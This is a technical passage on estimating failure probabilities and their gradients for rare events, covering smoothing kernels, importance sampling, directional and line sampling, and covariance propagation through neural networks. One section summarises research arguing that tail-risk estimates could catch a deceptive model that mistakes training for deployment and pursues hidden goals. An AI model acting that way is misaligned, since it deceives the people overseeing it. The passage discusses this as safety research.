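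Because a ramp has a slope, training software can differentiate it by backpropagation, like any other loss. This works even when changing θ moves the boundary, as long as the margin varies smoothly with θ.

### From the ramp to the exact derivative

Let S be any smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and let k be its slope, a symmetric bump of area 1. The smoothed failure probability is E[S(−g/h)], and its derivative is

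d/dθ E[S(−g/h)] = −E[(1/h) k(g/h) ∂g/∂θ].

Moving the derivative inside the average is legitimate here because the ramp has no jump. As h shrinks, the factor (1/h)k(g/h) gets narrower and taller but keeps its area of 1, so it approaches the Dirac delta. At the same time the ramp approaches the failure indicator. The limit is the exact derivative given earlier:

dp/dθ = −E[δ(g) ∂g/∂θ].

Papaioannou, Breitung and Straub, in *Reliability sensitivity analysis with Monte Carlo methods*, prove this convergence for the Gaussian ramp under some regularity conditions.

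*Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Written for the margin, it is

dp/dθ = −(density of g at 0) × (average of ∂g/∂θ among runs with g = 0).

The first factor measures how many runs are near the boundary, and the second how fast those runs move when θ changes. The second can be zero even if θ affects every run. In one of the paper's examples, a parameter shifts weight from one normal input to another while keeping the total variance fixed. The output of nearly every run changes, but the changes cancel among runs at the threshold, so the failure probability stays the same.

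To estimate the derivative, the developer keeps h above zero and averages −(1/h)k(g/h) ∂g/∂θ over samples. Statisticians call k a kernel. The simplest kernel is a rectangle, which counts only runs whose margin is within h/2 of zero. The ramp can also be the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(g/h)), which *Chance-Constrained Optimal Design of Porous Thermal Insulation Systems Under Spatially Correlated Uncertainty* (2025) describes as a common way to make such problems differentiable.

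The shape of the ramp matters more for rare failures than for common ones. In the running example with h = 0.5, the Gaussian ramp makes the failure probability 5.5 times too high, but the sigmoid makes it 73 times too high. Part of the difference arises because the sigmoid is a wider ramp for the same h. The rest comes from its tail, which falls only exponentially with distance from the boundary, much more slowly than a bell curve. Most of the sigmoid's estimate therefore comes from runs with X around 2, which are common and far from failing. *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019) avoids this with a ramp that is exactly 0 or 1 outside a finite zone.

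### Bias against noise

A narrow ramp gives a noisy gradient because few runs land in the zone, and a wide one gives a biased gradient because it includes runs too far from the boundary. Torii and Novotny, in *A Priori Error Estimates for Local Reliability-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, quantify this for the rectangular kernel with N plain samples. Their formulas are simplest when a change in θ moves the margin one for one, as in the running example. Write p′ and p‴ for the first and third derivatives of p. Then

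bias ≈ h² p‴/24

variance ≈ p′/(Nh).

Torii and Novotny show that, for small h, the kernel estimate is equivalent to computing p at θ + h/2 and θ − h/2 on the same inputs and dividing the difference by h. Its variance per run is therefore the same as for the finite step δ considered earlier, with h in place of δ, and its bias is given by a standard result for such differences.

Minimising the squared bias plus the variance gives

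h⁵ = 144 p′/(N p‴²).

The best width therefore shrinks only as N^(−1/5), and the total error shrinks as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−1/2) for the score formula. In the running example p‴ is 15φ(4), so a total error of 10% takes about 3.5 million runs with h = 0.27, close to the 3.2 million that the score formula needs. Smoothing is competitive for the rough gradients that training usually relies on, but reducing the error to 1% takes about 1.1 billion runs, compared with about 320 million for the score formula.

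Torii and Novotny checked the formulas on a cantilever beam and on a random process that must stay below a barrier. The barrier problem has 100 random inputs and a failure probability of about 0.001. The measured errors agreed with the predictions in both problems, although the derivation assumes a single input. For the barrier problem, the formula gives an error of about 10% with 100,000 samples at the best width. Torii and Novotny conclude that derivatives are harder to compute for parameters that move the boundary than for parameters of the distribution. Their analysis supports this for smoothing and finite differences, but not for methods that integrate over the boundary exactly.

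The two kinds of parameter are also closely related. *A unified framework for local sensitivity analysis of probability of failure*, by Torii, Miguel and Lopez, replaces the fixed parameter θ with a random variable that has mean θ and a small standard deviation h. The score formula then applies, as it does when noise is added to the output, and the result converges to the Dirac-delta derivative as h goes to 0. In this sense the kernel formula is a limiting case of the score-function method, and a developer can reuse software written for one method for the other.

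Torii and colleagues tested the idea on a case where a run fails if a standard normal input exceeds ½, which happens 31% of the time. The estimated derivative was 25% too small at h = 1, 8% too small at h = 0.5 and 0.2% too small at h = 0.0625. A Gaussian ramp of the same width gives the same errors, but the mean square of one run grows like 1/h as h shrinks, compared with 1/h² for the score formula. That is why sampling the noise in the running example took ten times as many runs as averaging it out. Torii and colleagues used 100 million samples, so noise hardly affected their results.

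The formula for the best width is hard to use because it contains p‴, which is harder to estimate than the gradient. Chiron, Morio and Dubreuil (2023), in *A Review on Local Failure Probability Sensitivity Analysis*, call the computation intractable in practice. Papaioannou and colleagues suggest trying several widths on the same samples and keeping the smallest one whose estimated noise is below a target. This adds almost no computation, because the margins and their derivatives don't have to be recomputed.

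They illustrate the trade-off on a problem identical to the running example, using about 12.6 million plain samples, enough to estimate p to within 5%. At that sample size, the best width for a Gaussian ramp is about 0.06, which gives a bias of 2.7% and noise of 5.3%. However, the selection rule is based only on the noise. With too few samples, it will select a wide ramp, and nothing in its output will reveal the bias.

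### Why rarer failures need a narrower ramp

The bias can be computed exactly in the running example. The Gaussian ramp is equivalent to adding independent noise of standard deviation h to X, and the sum is normal with variance 1 + h². The smoothed failure probability at θ = 0 is therefore

Q(4/√(1 + h²)) = Φ(−4/√(1 + h²)).

At h = 0.1 the smoothed failure probability is 3.44 × 10⁻⁵, which is 9% too high, the same excess as with sampled noise. At h = 0.5 it is 1.73 × 10⁻⁴, about 5.5 times the true value. The smoothed gradient is φ(4/√(1 + h²))/√(1 + h²), which is 8% too high at h = 0.1 and 4.4 times the true value at h = 0.5.

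Averaging over both sides of the threshold overestimates the failure probability because runs that just miss the threshold outnumber runs that just exceed it. The density of X at 3.9 is 48% higher than at 4, while the density at 4.1 is only 33% lower. The density falls more steeply further into the tail, so the same ramp causes a larger relative error there. The table gives the ratio of the smoothed value to the true one for higher thresholds.

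| Threshold | True p | p, h = 0.1 | Gradient, h = 0.1 | p, h = 0.5 | Gradient, h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.09 | 1.08 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.20 | 1.19 | 41 | 33 |
| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1.65 | 1.63 | 25,000 | 20,000 |

For a small h and a high threshold c, the relative bias is close to h²c²/2, so h has to shrink in proportion to 1/c to keep the bias constant. For a 10% bias in p, h can be about 0.11 at a threshold of 4 but only about 0.04 at a threshold of 10. The ramp has to narrow because failures lie closer to the threshold as they get rarer. A run that exceeds 4 does so by 0.23 on average, and a run that exceeds 10 by only about 0.1, so a ramp of width 0.5 is wide compared with either excess.

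General-purpose rules can choose a poor h in the tail, where it is better to scale h by the typical size of a failure than by the standard deviation of the whole output distribution. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* uses Scott's rule, which sets h from that standard deviation and the number of samples. With 1,000 samples near the threshold, the rule would give h = 0.27 in the running example, and the gradient would be 64% too high. Royset and Polak also scale their noise by a standard deviation of the margin.

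Smoothing affects the gradient of log p much less. It inflates p and its gradient by similar factors, which mostly cancel when the gradient is divided by p. In the running example, the smoothed value of d log p/dθ is about 1/(1 + h²) times the true one at every threshold in the table, so it is 1% too low at h = 0.1 and about 20% too low at h = 0.5. A developer who trains on log p could therefore use a wider ramp than the errors in p suggest.

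This cancellation depends on the near misses resembling the failures. Suppose 1% of inputs put the model in a different situation, where the margin is always 0.2. None of these runs fails, but a Gaussian ramp with h = 0.1 counts each as 0.023 of a failure. Together they add 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ to the smoothed probability, seven times the true p. If θ changes their margin at the same rate as in the other runs, they contribute 40 times as much to the gradient as the real failures do. Training on this gradient would mostly move harmless runs further from the boundary.

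The amount of smoothing also depends on the scale of the margin. If a classifier's outputs all double during training, its decisions stay the same, but a ramp of fixed width h covers half as much of the input space. A developer who wants a constant level of smoothing has to rescale h as the model changes.

### Smoothing does not find failures

The ramp gives a useful gradient only if some runs come near the threshold. With a ramp width of h = 0.1, a batch of 1,000 plain runs in the example has a 94% chance of containing none within 0.2 of the threshold. The largest X in a typical batch is about 3.2, eight ramp widths below the threshold, where the slope of a Gaussian ramp is practically zero. Widening the ramp to h = 0.5 lets more runs contribute, but the gradient is 4.4 times too high and still has noise of 70%. Even at the best width for a 10% error, only about 125 of the 3.5 million runs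 land close enough to the threshold to contribute to the estimate.

Importance sampling supplies the missing runs, and each term then carries its importance weight:

dp/dθ ≈ −E_q[(π(x)/q(x)) (1/h) k(g/h) ∂g/∂θ].

With the proposal centred at 4 and h = 0.1, about 610 runs give 10% noise, while plain sampling needs 1.9 million. The 8% bias is unchanged, because importance sampling corrects for sampling from the proposal but not for replacing the failure indicator with a ramp.

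The combination also remains efficient as failures get rarer, by the standard used earlier for importance sampling. If the proposal is centred at the threshold c, the relative variance of one run is about 0.71/h − 1 for small h, for any c. Since h has to shrink like 1/c to keep the bias steady, the variance grows roughly in proportion to c. Setting h = 0.3/c keeps the bias between 4% and 5%. Reaching 10% noise then takes about 850 runs at a threshold of 4 and 2,260 at a threshold of 10, although p falls by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁸ between the two.

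A proposal that works well for p may work poorly for the smoothed gradient, because the perfect proposal for p draws only failing runs and the kernel needs runs on both sides of the boundary. In the example with h = 0.1, the perfect proposal would miss the passing half of the zone and return only 37% of the true gradient. Chiron and colleagues point out that, under plain sampling, the error of the smoothed gradient depends on the derivatives of p rather than on p itself. A better estimate of the failure probability therefore does not guarantee a better gradient.

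Papaioannou and colleagues tested the combination on a cantilever beam with random loads. They located the most likely failure with 1,000 runs, centred a proposal there, and chose the smallest width that kept the noise near 5%. For failure by yielding (probability 0.003), another 50,000 runs gave p to within 0.3%, but the derivatives with respect to the beam's width and height were about 6% too small. For failure by excessive bending (probability 0.00025), all three derivatives were about 6% too large. Errors of this size are acceptable for many designs, but the noise was 4 to 5%, so it is unclear how much of the error is bias.

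When the failures' location is unknown, sampling can move toward them in stages. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* uses subset simulation, which repeatedly keeps the 10% of runs closest to failure and generates new runs from them. Each stage covers a known share of the original distribution, so the kernel estimate can weight its samples correctly. Three stages of 1,000 runs each reach probabilities of about 0.001. The method still works less well for parameters that rarely affect the response. In a model of a five-storey building, the stiffness of the second storey has no effect in 80% of runs, which increases the variance of its derivative.

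In *Sequential importance sampling for structural reliability*, Papaioannou, Straub and Papadimitriou move the samples towards failure by repeatedly reweighting them. As Chiron and colleagues describe, the method uses a decreasing sequence of smoothing widths, and a later version also uses the final samples to estimate the gradient. Wide ramps can guide the search without biasing the estimate, because the importance weights correct for whatever distribution the samples end up with. Only the ramp in the final estimate causes bias, so it can be much narrower than those used in the search.

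### Convergence as the ramp narrows

A small gradient error at one value of θ does not guarantee that an optimiser will converge to the right θ. The best results on convergence come from chance-constrained optimisation, which minimises an objective while keeping the probability of breaking a constraint below a limit. Kannan and Luedtke (2018), in *A stochastic approximation method for approximating the efficient frontier*, instead minimise the probability of a violation subject to a limit on the objective. They replace the jump in the failure indicator with a sequence of increasingly steep ramps.

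As the smoothing shrinks to zero, the lowest smoothed probability converges to the lowest true probability, and any limit of the smoothed problems' best solutions is a best solution of the true problem. The proof requires a bounded set of designs and zero probability of landing exactly on the failure boundary. It also assumes that the optimiser finds the global minimum each time, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

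The guarantee is weaker for local solutions. Every strict local minimum of the true probability is the limit of some sequence of local minima of the smoothed problems, but the sequence an optimiser follows could converge elsewhere. Kannan and Luedtke have to assume that the margin's distribution is continuously differentiable near the boundary to show that points with zero smoothed gradient converge to points with zero true gradient. They call this assumption "quite strong". A language model with a finite set of prompts and deterministic replies does not satisfy the assumption, because its true failure probability is a step function.

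All these results require the width to go to zero. *Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Approaches for Affine Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programs* (2022) analyses the case where the width stays fixed. The limit then solves the smoothed problem but need not satisfy the original constraint. One precaution is to shift the ramp so that it is never below the failure indicator. The smoothed probability is then an upper bound on the true one, so any design that meets the smoothed constraint also meets the original one. However, the resulting design is more cautious than necessary.

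The shape of the loss depends on the samples as well as the ramp. Kannan and Luedtke give a two-variable example in which a fixed set of 10,000 samples creates local minima that the true problem doesn't have. Smoothing removes some of this roughness, and they avoid the rest by drawing fresh samples at every step, as is common in neural network training.

Even a smooth failure probability can be a poor guide for an optimiser, because it is nearly flat wherever it is close to 0 or 1. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues therefore constrain a quantile instead. Requiring at most 5% of runs to break a constraint is the same as requiring the 95th percentile of the constraint function to be on the safe side, and the percentile still changes at a useful rate where the probability is nearly flat. In their test on a one-variable problem with a standard solver, the quantile version took 6 iterations however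 wide the search range was. The probability version took between 6 and 36 when the range was bounded, and with no bounds it stopped at a point that violated the constraint.

In the running example, any fixed quantile of the output changes by the same amount as θ, so its derivative is 1 however rare the failure is. But estimating the quantile still requires samples from the tail. With a tolerance of 0.001%, a plain sample of 100,000 runs would contain on average only one run beyond the quantile.

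## Integrating over the failure boundary along lines and directions

If the inputs have a known distribution, the developer can avoid the ramp and its bias. The developer finds the exact point along a line through the input space where runs start to fail, then computes the probability of landing beyond it. That probability changes smoothly as θ moves the point, so its derivative is useful without any smoothing width. Structural engineers developed this approach for buildings under random loads, and stochastic programmers developed it for optimising decisions under random constraints.

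### The gradient as a surface integral

When θ changes, the failure boundary moves and sweeps over some inputs. The gradient is the rate at which it sweeps up probability:

dp/dθ = −∫ [(∂g/∂θ) / ‖∇ₓg‖] π(x) dS, taken over the surface g = 0.

Here π(x) is the density of the inputs, ∇ₓg is the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, and dS is the area of a small patch of the boundary. ∂g/∂θ is how fast the margin changes with θ at a fixed input. Dividing it by the steepness ‖∇ₓg‖ gives the speed of the boundary. For example, if the margin falls by 0.1 where its slope is 2 per unit of distance, the boundary moves by 0.05. Multiplying by the density and the area of the patch gives the probability swept up. The minus sign appears because a rising margin shrinks the failure region.

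This is the Dirac-delta derivative with the spike already integrated out. Doubling every margin doubles both ∂g/∂θ and ‖∇ₓg‖, so the result doesn't depend on the margin's scale, unlike with a ramp of fixed width. If θ also changes the distribution of the inputs, a second term appears. *Derivatives of probability functions and some applications* (1995) gives the general derivative as a sum of volume and surface integrals.

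The formula is hard to evaluate because the integral over a curved surface in many dimensions has no simple form. But if the inputs are independent standard normals and the boundary is a plane at distance β from the origin, the density integrates to φ(β) over the plane. *Segmental multi-point linearization for parameter sensitivity approximation in reliability analysis* (Liu, Paulino and Gardoni, 2016) therefore replaces a curved boundary with several flat pieces. Engineers often use just one, the plane that touches the boundary at the failure point nearest the origin. This takes little computation, but Liu and colleagues warn that differentiating an approximation generally enlarges its error, so a good estimate of p may still have an inaccurate gradient.

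### Following a ray to the boundary

An exact method for curved boundaries starts by splitting the random input into a direction and a length. Researchers in stochastic programming call this split the spherical-radial decomposition. For a vector of n independent standard normals, the direction v is uniform on the unit sphere, and the length R is independent of v and follows a chi distribution with n degrees of freedom, whose density χ(r) and tail probability T(r) = P(R > r) are known. *Enhanced sequential directional importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2024) describes the corresponding engineering method, directional sampling, which estimates p by averaging T over random directions.

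Van Ackooij and Henrion (2013), in *Gradient formulae for nonlinear probabilistic constraints with Gaussian and Gaussian-like distributions*, prove that the same directions also give the gradient. If each ray crosses the boundary at most once, the algorithm is:

1. Draw a direction v uniformly from the sphere.
2. Solve g(rv; θ) = 0 for the crossing distance r. A few steps of Newton's method usually suffice. A ray that never crosses contributes 0.
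3. Record T(r), the probability that an input in this direction fails.
4. Differentiate T(r) with respect to θ, and average over directions.

The last step uses the implicit function theorem. As θ changes, r has to change so that the margin at the crossing stays at zero:

∂g/∂θ + (∇ₓg · v) dr/dθ = 0, so dr/dθ = −(∂g/∂θ)/(∇ₓg · v).

The derivative of T is −χ, which gives

dp/dθ = E[χ(r) (∂g/∂θ)/(∇ₓg · v)].

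The denominator is negative because the margin falls as the ray enters the failure region. For a neural network, one backward pass at the crossing point gives ∂g/∂θ for every parameter, without differentiating through the search that found the point.

### A straight boundary in two dimensions

Suppose the output in the running example depends on two inputs, Y = θ + (X₁ + X₂)/√2. The scaled sum is still standard normal, so p and its derivative are unchanged. The boundary is a straight line at distance 4 − θ from the origin. Along this line, ∂g/∂θ is −1 and the steepness is 1, so the surface integral is φ(4) at θ = 0.

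Directional sampling reaches the same answer ray by ray. A ray at angle α from the shortest path to the boundary crosses it at r = (4 − θ)/cos α. Rays pointing the other way, which are half of the total, never cross. In two dimensions T(r) = exp(−r²/2), so the failure probability is 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ along the shortest path but only 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ at 45 degrees. At θ = 0, a crossing ray contributes (4/cos²α) exp(−8/cos²α) to the gradient. Substituting t = tan α, the average over all directions is

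(4/2π) e⁻⁸ ∫ exp(−8t²) dt = e⁻⁸/√(2π) = φ(4),

with t running from −∞ to ∞.

The estimate is unbiased, and about 630 directions give a relative error of 10%. Each direction takes several runs to find the crossing, but the score formula with plain sampling needs 3.2 million runs for the same error. For a threshold c, the relative variance of the estimate from one direction is √π(c + 1/(2c)) − 1, so the number of directions needed rises only to about 1,700 at c = 10.

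This efficiency disappears in high dimensions. If the model also has inputs that don't affect Y, the same accuracy takes about 29,000 directions with ten inputs in total and 2.3 million with 1,000. A random vector with many components has nearly the same length on every draw, so integrating over the length removes little of the randomness. Almost all of it is in the direction, and failure is likely along few directions.

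### Choosing better directions

Line sampling avoids this problem by using parallel lines. The developer picks one direction that leads towards the failures, draws the other coordinates at random, and follows a line in that direction from each draw. The position along the line is a standard normal variable, so the tail probability beyond a crossing at distance t is Q(t). The implicit function theorem again gives the derivative of t.

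In the running example, if the lines are perpendicular to the boundary, they all cross it at distance 4. A single line then gives p and its derivative exactly, however many irrelevant inputs there are. If the direction is wrong by 10 degrees, estimating the gradient with a 10% error takes about 60 lines. If it is wrong by 30 degrees, it takes about 2,400. *Impact probability computation of Near-Earth Objects using Monte Carlo Line Sampling* (2019) applies the method to asteroids and states that it is at least as accurate as plain sampling whatever the direction, as long as the search finds where the lines enter and leave the failure region.

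No single direction is perpendicular to a strongly curved boundary everywhere. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, fit a quadratic surface to the boundary at the nearest failure and sample near it. Their error bound grows only as a mild polynomial in the dimension. However, the method estimates p rather than its gradient and assumes most of the failure probability lies near a single point.

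Directional importance sampling still uses rays, but draws more of them towards the failures and corrects for this with importance weights. If the developer doesn't know where the failures are, *Rare event estimation with sequential directional importance sampling (SDIS)* (2022) describes a staged version that starts with plain sampling and then switches to rays.

### Buildings under random loads

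The strongest results are for structures that respond linearly to a random load such as an earthquake. The structure fails if any displacement exceeds its limit at any moment (a first-passage failure). With a Gaussian load, each displacement at each time step is a linear function of the random inputs, so each limit at each time step defines a plane whose distance from the origin is easy to compute. The failure boundary consists of pieces of these planes.

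*Surface decomposition method for sensitivity analysis of first-passage dynamic reliability* samples this boundary directly. The algorithm picks a plane at random, favouring planes with a high individual failure probability. It then draws a Gaussian input and projects it perpendicularly onto the plane. If the projected input breaks any other limit, it isn't on the true boundary and contributes 0. Otherwise it contributes φ(β) times the speed of the boundary at that point, divided by the probability of picking that plane.

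The table gives the number of evaluations needed for a relative error of at most 10% in every derivative. Each evaluation checks one random load against all the limits.

| Structure | Random inputs | Parameters | Failure probability | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 1,000 | 2 | 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 839 |
| Oscillator | 1,000 | 2 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 437 |
| Oscillator | 1,000 | 2 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 346 |
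| Oscillator | 1,000 | 2 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 267 |
| 20-storey building | 1,500 | 40 | 3.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,663 |
| 20-storey building | 1,500 | 40 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 953 |
| 20-storey building | 1,500 | 40 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 877 |

The building has 30,000 limits. Finite differences with importance sampling took between 292,000 and 1.84 million evaluations to estimate just one derivative of its failure probability to the same accuracy. The new method reuses its evaluations for all 40 parameters, but it also needs one structural analysis per parameter, which the table doesn't include. The top-storey damper took the most samples, and the first-storey damper had the largest effect on the failure probability.

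Unusually, the method needs less computation as failures get rarer. A likely reason is that a structure that barely reaches a high limit at one moment seldom exceeds it at neighbouring moments, so the method wastes fewer samples.

*First-passage reliability sensitivity analysis of linear systems subjected to non-Gaussian wind excitations* (Xian, Cheung and Su, 2026) extends the method to wind. Wind force depends on the square of the wind speed, so the pieces of the boundary are curved. In the paper's two examples, fewer than 100 evaluations were typically enough for 10% accuracy. The curves are still quadratic functions of Gaussian inputs, so the geometry is known in advance.

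Engineers have also used such gradients to improve designs. In *An efficient approach for reliability-based optimization of linear dynamical structures* (2021), Jerez, Jensen and colleagues minimised the total stiffness of a two-storey structure, as a stand-in for its cost, while keeping the failure probability at or below 0.001. They estimated both the probability and its gradient using directional importance sampling with 1,000 samples. After five steps, the cost fell from 2.80 to 2.29, and the failure probability was exactly at the limit. They had not yet tested the approach on large structures.

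Neural network training usually uses much smaller samples at each step. Bernhard, Heitsch and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous stochastic gradient and spherical radial decomposition*, come closer to this by following a few rays per step and reusing gradients from earlier steps. Unlike an earlier version without rays, their method doesn't need to smooth the failure indicator. In three-dimensional tests with 500 repetitions each, the median solution met the required probability and the worst missed it by about 2%. But these tests allowed failure probabilities of 20% to 90%, so they provide little evidence about rare failures.

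### What a neural network would need

For a neural network, the first difficulty is finding all the crossings. Van Ackooij and Henrion ensure that each ray has at most one crossing by assuming that the safe inputs form a convex region containing the origin. Given convexity and at least one input with a strictly positive margin, the origin is safe whenever more than half of all inputs are safe. They also require either a bounded safe region or a limit on how fast ∂g/∂θ grows with the input, so that very distant crossings don't matter.

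The safe region of a network is generally not convex, so a ray may enter and leave the failure region many times. The gradient formula still works if the developer sums the contributions of all the crossings, with |∇ₓg · v| in the denominator and a minus sign in front. But missing a crossing can cause a large error. Suppose the model in the running example failed only when Y was between 4 and 4.1. The correct derivative would be φ(4) − φ(4.1), and a search that stopped at the first crossing would return three times that value.

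Without convexity, a ray can also graze a curved failure region. As the ray's direction approaches tangency, ∇ₓg · v approaches zero and the ray's contribution to the gradient grows like one over the square root of the angle between the ray and the tangent direction. These contributions have a finite mean but infinite variance, so a few rays can dominate the estimate.

The failure boundary of a network of rectified linear units is made of flat pieces, which makes crossings easier to find. Along any line the margin consists of straight segments, so software can find every crossing by tracking where units switch on or off. The boundary has corners where the pieces meet, but Bernhard and colleagues show for a class of convex regions that the rays through corners have zero probability and don't prevent the gradient estimate from converging. In *Subdifferential characterization of probability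 functions under Gaussian distribution*, Hantoute, Henrion and Pérez-Aros use a generalised derivative to give formulas for margins with kinks. They also point out that a failure probability can have kinks even when all the functions that define it are smooth.

The number of pieces is a more serious obstacle. An engineer can list all 30,000 planes for a building before sampling, but a large network can have far too many pieces to list. Line sampling doesn't need the list, but it needs directions that lead to the important failures. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai and Huang, 2021) argues that in high dimensions, finding the most significant failure points may be enough, because missing the others need not affect a typical estimate of p. This is less reassuring for the gradient, since a parameter may affect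 only the less common failures.

The developer also has to know the probability of landing beyond each crossing. This is easy to compute for Gaussian noise added to a fixed image, but photographs have no known density. One workaround is to generate images from Gaussian noise with a second network and treat the two networks as one model. The rays then run through the space of noise inputs, and p is the failure probability on generated images, which may differ from the probability on real ones.

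This approach doesn't work for text when θ affects only how the model responds to a random prompt. There are no valid prompts between one choice of token and another, so there is no boundary crossing to differentiate. Fixing all but one token and adding up the probabilities of the choices that lead to failure doesn't help, because those probabilities don't depend on θ. If the model samples the token, the sum varies smoothly with θ and gives an exact derivative for that one choice, but computing it requires checking every token in the vocabulary.

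## Differentiating a propagated distribution of activations

For a neural network, sampling, smoothing and boundary integration all rely on finding runs that fail or nearly fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on methods that compute p from the network's weights instead. These methods start with the distribution of inputs and approximate the distribution of each layer's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. They then calculate the chance of failure from the last layer's distribution.

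The algorithm propagates a distribution of activations through the network instead of running the network on individual inputs. Each step is a smooth function of the weights, so backpropagation can differentiate the result. Because it doesn't sample, the gradient has no variance, and all of its error is bias.

### Why estimate failures that nobody can find

Wu and Hilton give an example in which the probability of failure is easy to estimate even though a failing input is very hard to find. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits, and fails if it outputs one particular string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a given hash, so importance sampling would almost certainly return 0. Treating the hash as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

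ARC's essay on tail risk applies the same reasoning to a network's internal features. A detector might flag an action only if it scores too high in 20 directions at once. If a separate feature of the model controls each direction, and each feature is active on 1% of inputs, then the estimated failure probability is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. A developer can study each feature in ordinary samples, although the combination would never appear in them. This estimate assumes that the features are independent; if all 20 were always active together, the failure probability would be 1%.

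ARC argues that even a rough estimate could be enough to catch a deceptive model. Such a model would occasionally mistake training for deployment and act on its real goals. A benign model would fail far less often, because catastrophic actions are too complex to happen by accident.

ARC also proposes a form of adversarial training that doesn't require a failing input. The developer looks for a Gaussian distribution of inputs with a high estimated failure probability, then trains the model to lower that estimate.

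### Covariance propagation step by step

The simplest version, covariance propagation, treats the activations at each layer as jointly Gaussian. It therefore tracks only their means μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a network of linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs), the algorithm described by Gabriel Wu works as follows:

1. Start with the mean and covariance of the inputs.
2. At a linear layer, which maps x to Ax + b, replace μ with Aμ + b and Σ with AΣAᵀ. This step is exact for Gaussian activations.
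3. At a ReLU, compute the new mean and variance of each activation. If the activation had mean μ and standard deviation σ, and α = μ/σ, its new mean is μΦ(α) + σφ(α) and its new mean square is (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α). The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean.
4. Compute the new covariance of each pair of activations. The exact value generally requires numerical integration in two dimensions. A cheaper approximation multiplies the old covariance by Φ(αᵢ)Φ(αⱼ), the product of the two activations' chances of being positive.
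5. Replace the true distribution, which is no longer Gaussian, with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. This is moment matching.
6. Repeat until the last layer, where the failure margin g has some mean m and standard deviation s.

The estimated failure probability is the chance that a Gaussian margin is at most zero:

p̂ = Φ(−m/s).

Both m and s are smooth functions of the weights, so

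dp̂/dθ = −φ(m/s) d(m/s)/dθ.

Unlike the smoothing methods, this needs no width h, because the spread of the margin itself turns the sharp test into a smooth probability.

The running example has only a linear layer, so the method is exact. The margin 4 − θ − X has mean 4 − θ and standard deviation 1, which gives p̂ = Q(4 − θ) and a derivative of φ(4) at θ = 0. A single calculation replaces the 3.2 million plain samples needed for a 10% error. It would work just as well with the threshold at 40.

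Covariance propagation also takes a manageable amount of compute for small networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) count about 7n³ operations per layer of n units, while one forward pass takes about 2n² per layer. At a width of 256, covariance propagation therefore takes about as much compute as running 900 samples through the network.

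Wu and colleagues trace the idea of propagating a distribution of activations back at least to Frey and Hinton, who published formulas in 1999 for the mean and variance of a ReLU with Gaussian input. In 2018, Gast and Roth derived rules for propagating means and variances without the covariances. Wright and colleagues added the covariances in 2024 as an infinite series, whose first term is the approximation in step 4. Fischer and colleagues (2022) propagated the mean and covariance of each class of images through small networks and trained on the result, using handwritten digits among other data. Their task was ordinary classification, where the tails of the distribution matter much less than they do for a small failure probability.

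### What a matched mean and variance lose

Moment matching can be very inaccurate for a small probability. Suppose the output is Y = X², with X standard normal, and a run fails when Y exceeds 16. This happens when |X| > 4, so p = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Y has mean 1 and variance 2, so the threshold is 15/√2 = 10.6 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance exceeds it with probability 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶. This estimate is too small by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, even though the mean and variance are exact.

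The mean and variance don't determine the tail probability. A variable with mean 1 and variance 2 can exceed 16 with any probability up to 0.9%, by Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. Assuming a Gaussian distribution gives one value in that range, but a squared normal variable has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian.

The method can also overestimate the failure probability. X² is never negative, but the matched Gaussian is negative 24% of the time. If a run failed when X² was below zero, the method would report a 24% failure probability for a model that can't fail.

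Moment matching gives the best Gaussian fit as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. But KL divergence is an average over the true distribution, so rare events hardly affect it. In the X² example, getting the failure probability wrong by 21 orders of magnitude adds only about 0.003 to the divergence. ARC makes the same criticism of more flexible models of the activations. A feature that is highly informative about whether an action is lethal may be almost useless for describing typical behaviour, so a fit based on KL divergence would tend to leave it out. ARC lists the choice of a better measure as a major open question.

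A single ReLU can make the estimated probability and its derivatives very inaccurate. If the running example's output passes through a ReLU before the threshold test, the same runs fail. But the output now has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58, and the matched Gaussian gives p̂ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 92,000 times too small. The derivative of p̂ is about 14,000 times too small, while the derivative of log p̂ is 28, nearly seven times the true value of 4.23. Both derivatives have the right sign, but a developer balancing either one against an ordinary loss would get the balance badly wrong.

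Gabriel Wu suggests ReLU(X − 10) as a case where covariance propagation should beat sampling, because plain samples can't distinguish it from a function that is always 0. Wu proposes estimating how often its output exceeds 1. The true probability is Q(11) = 1.9 × 10⁻²⁸. But because the output is almost always 0, its standard deviation is only about 4 × 10⁻¹³, and the matched Gaussian gives a probability near exp(−3 × 10²⁴). The only advantage of this estimate over exactly 0 is that its logarithm is finite.

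Wide layers make the Gaussian assumption more reasonable, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. Suppose a run fails when a sum of independent squared normals exceeds its mean by four standard deviations. The matched Gaussian always gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The last column of the table adds a correction for the third cumulant, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. (Cumulants are a series of summary numbers that begins with the mean and variance, and all the later ones are zero for a Gaussian.)

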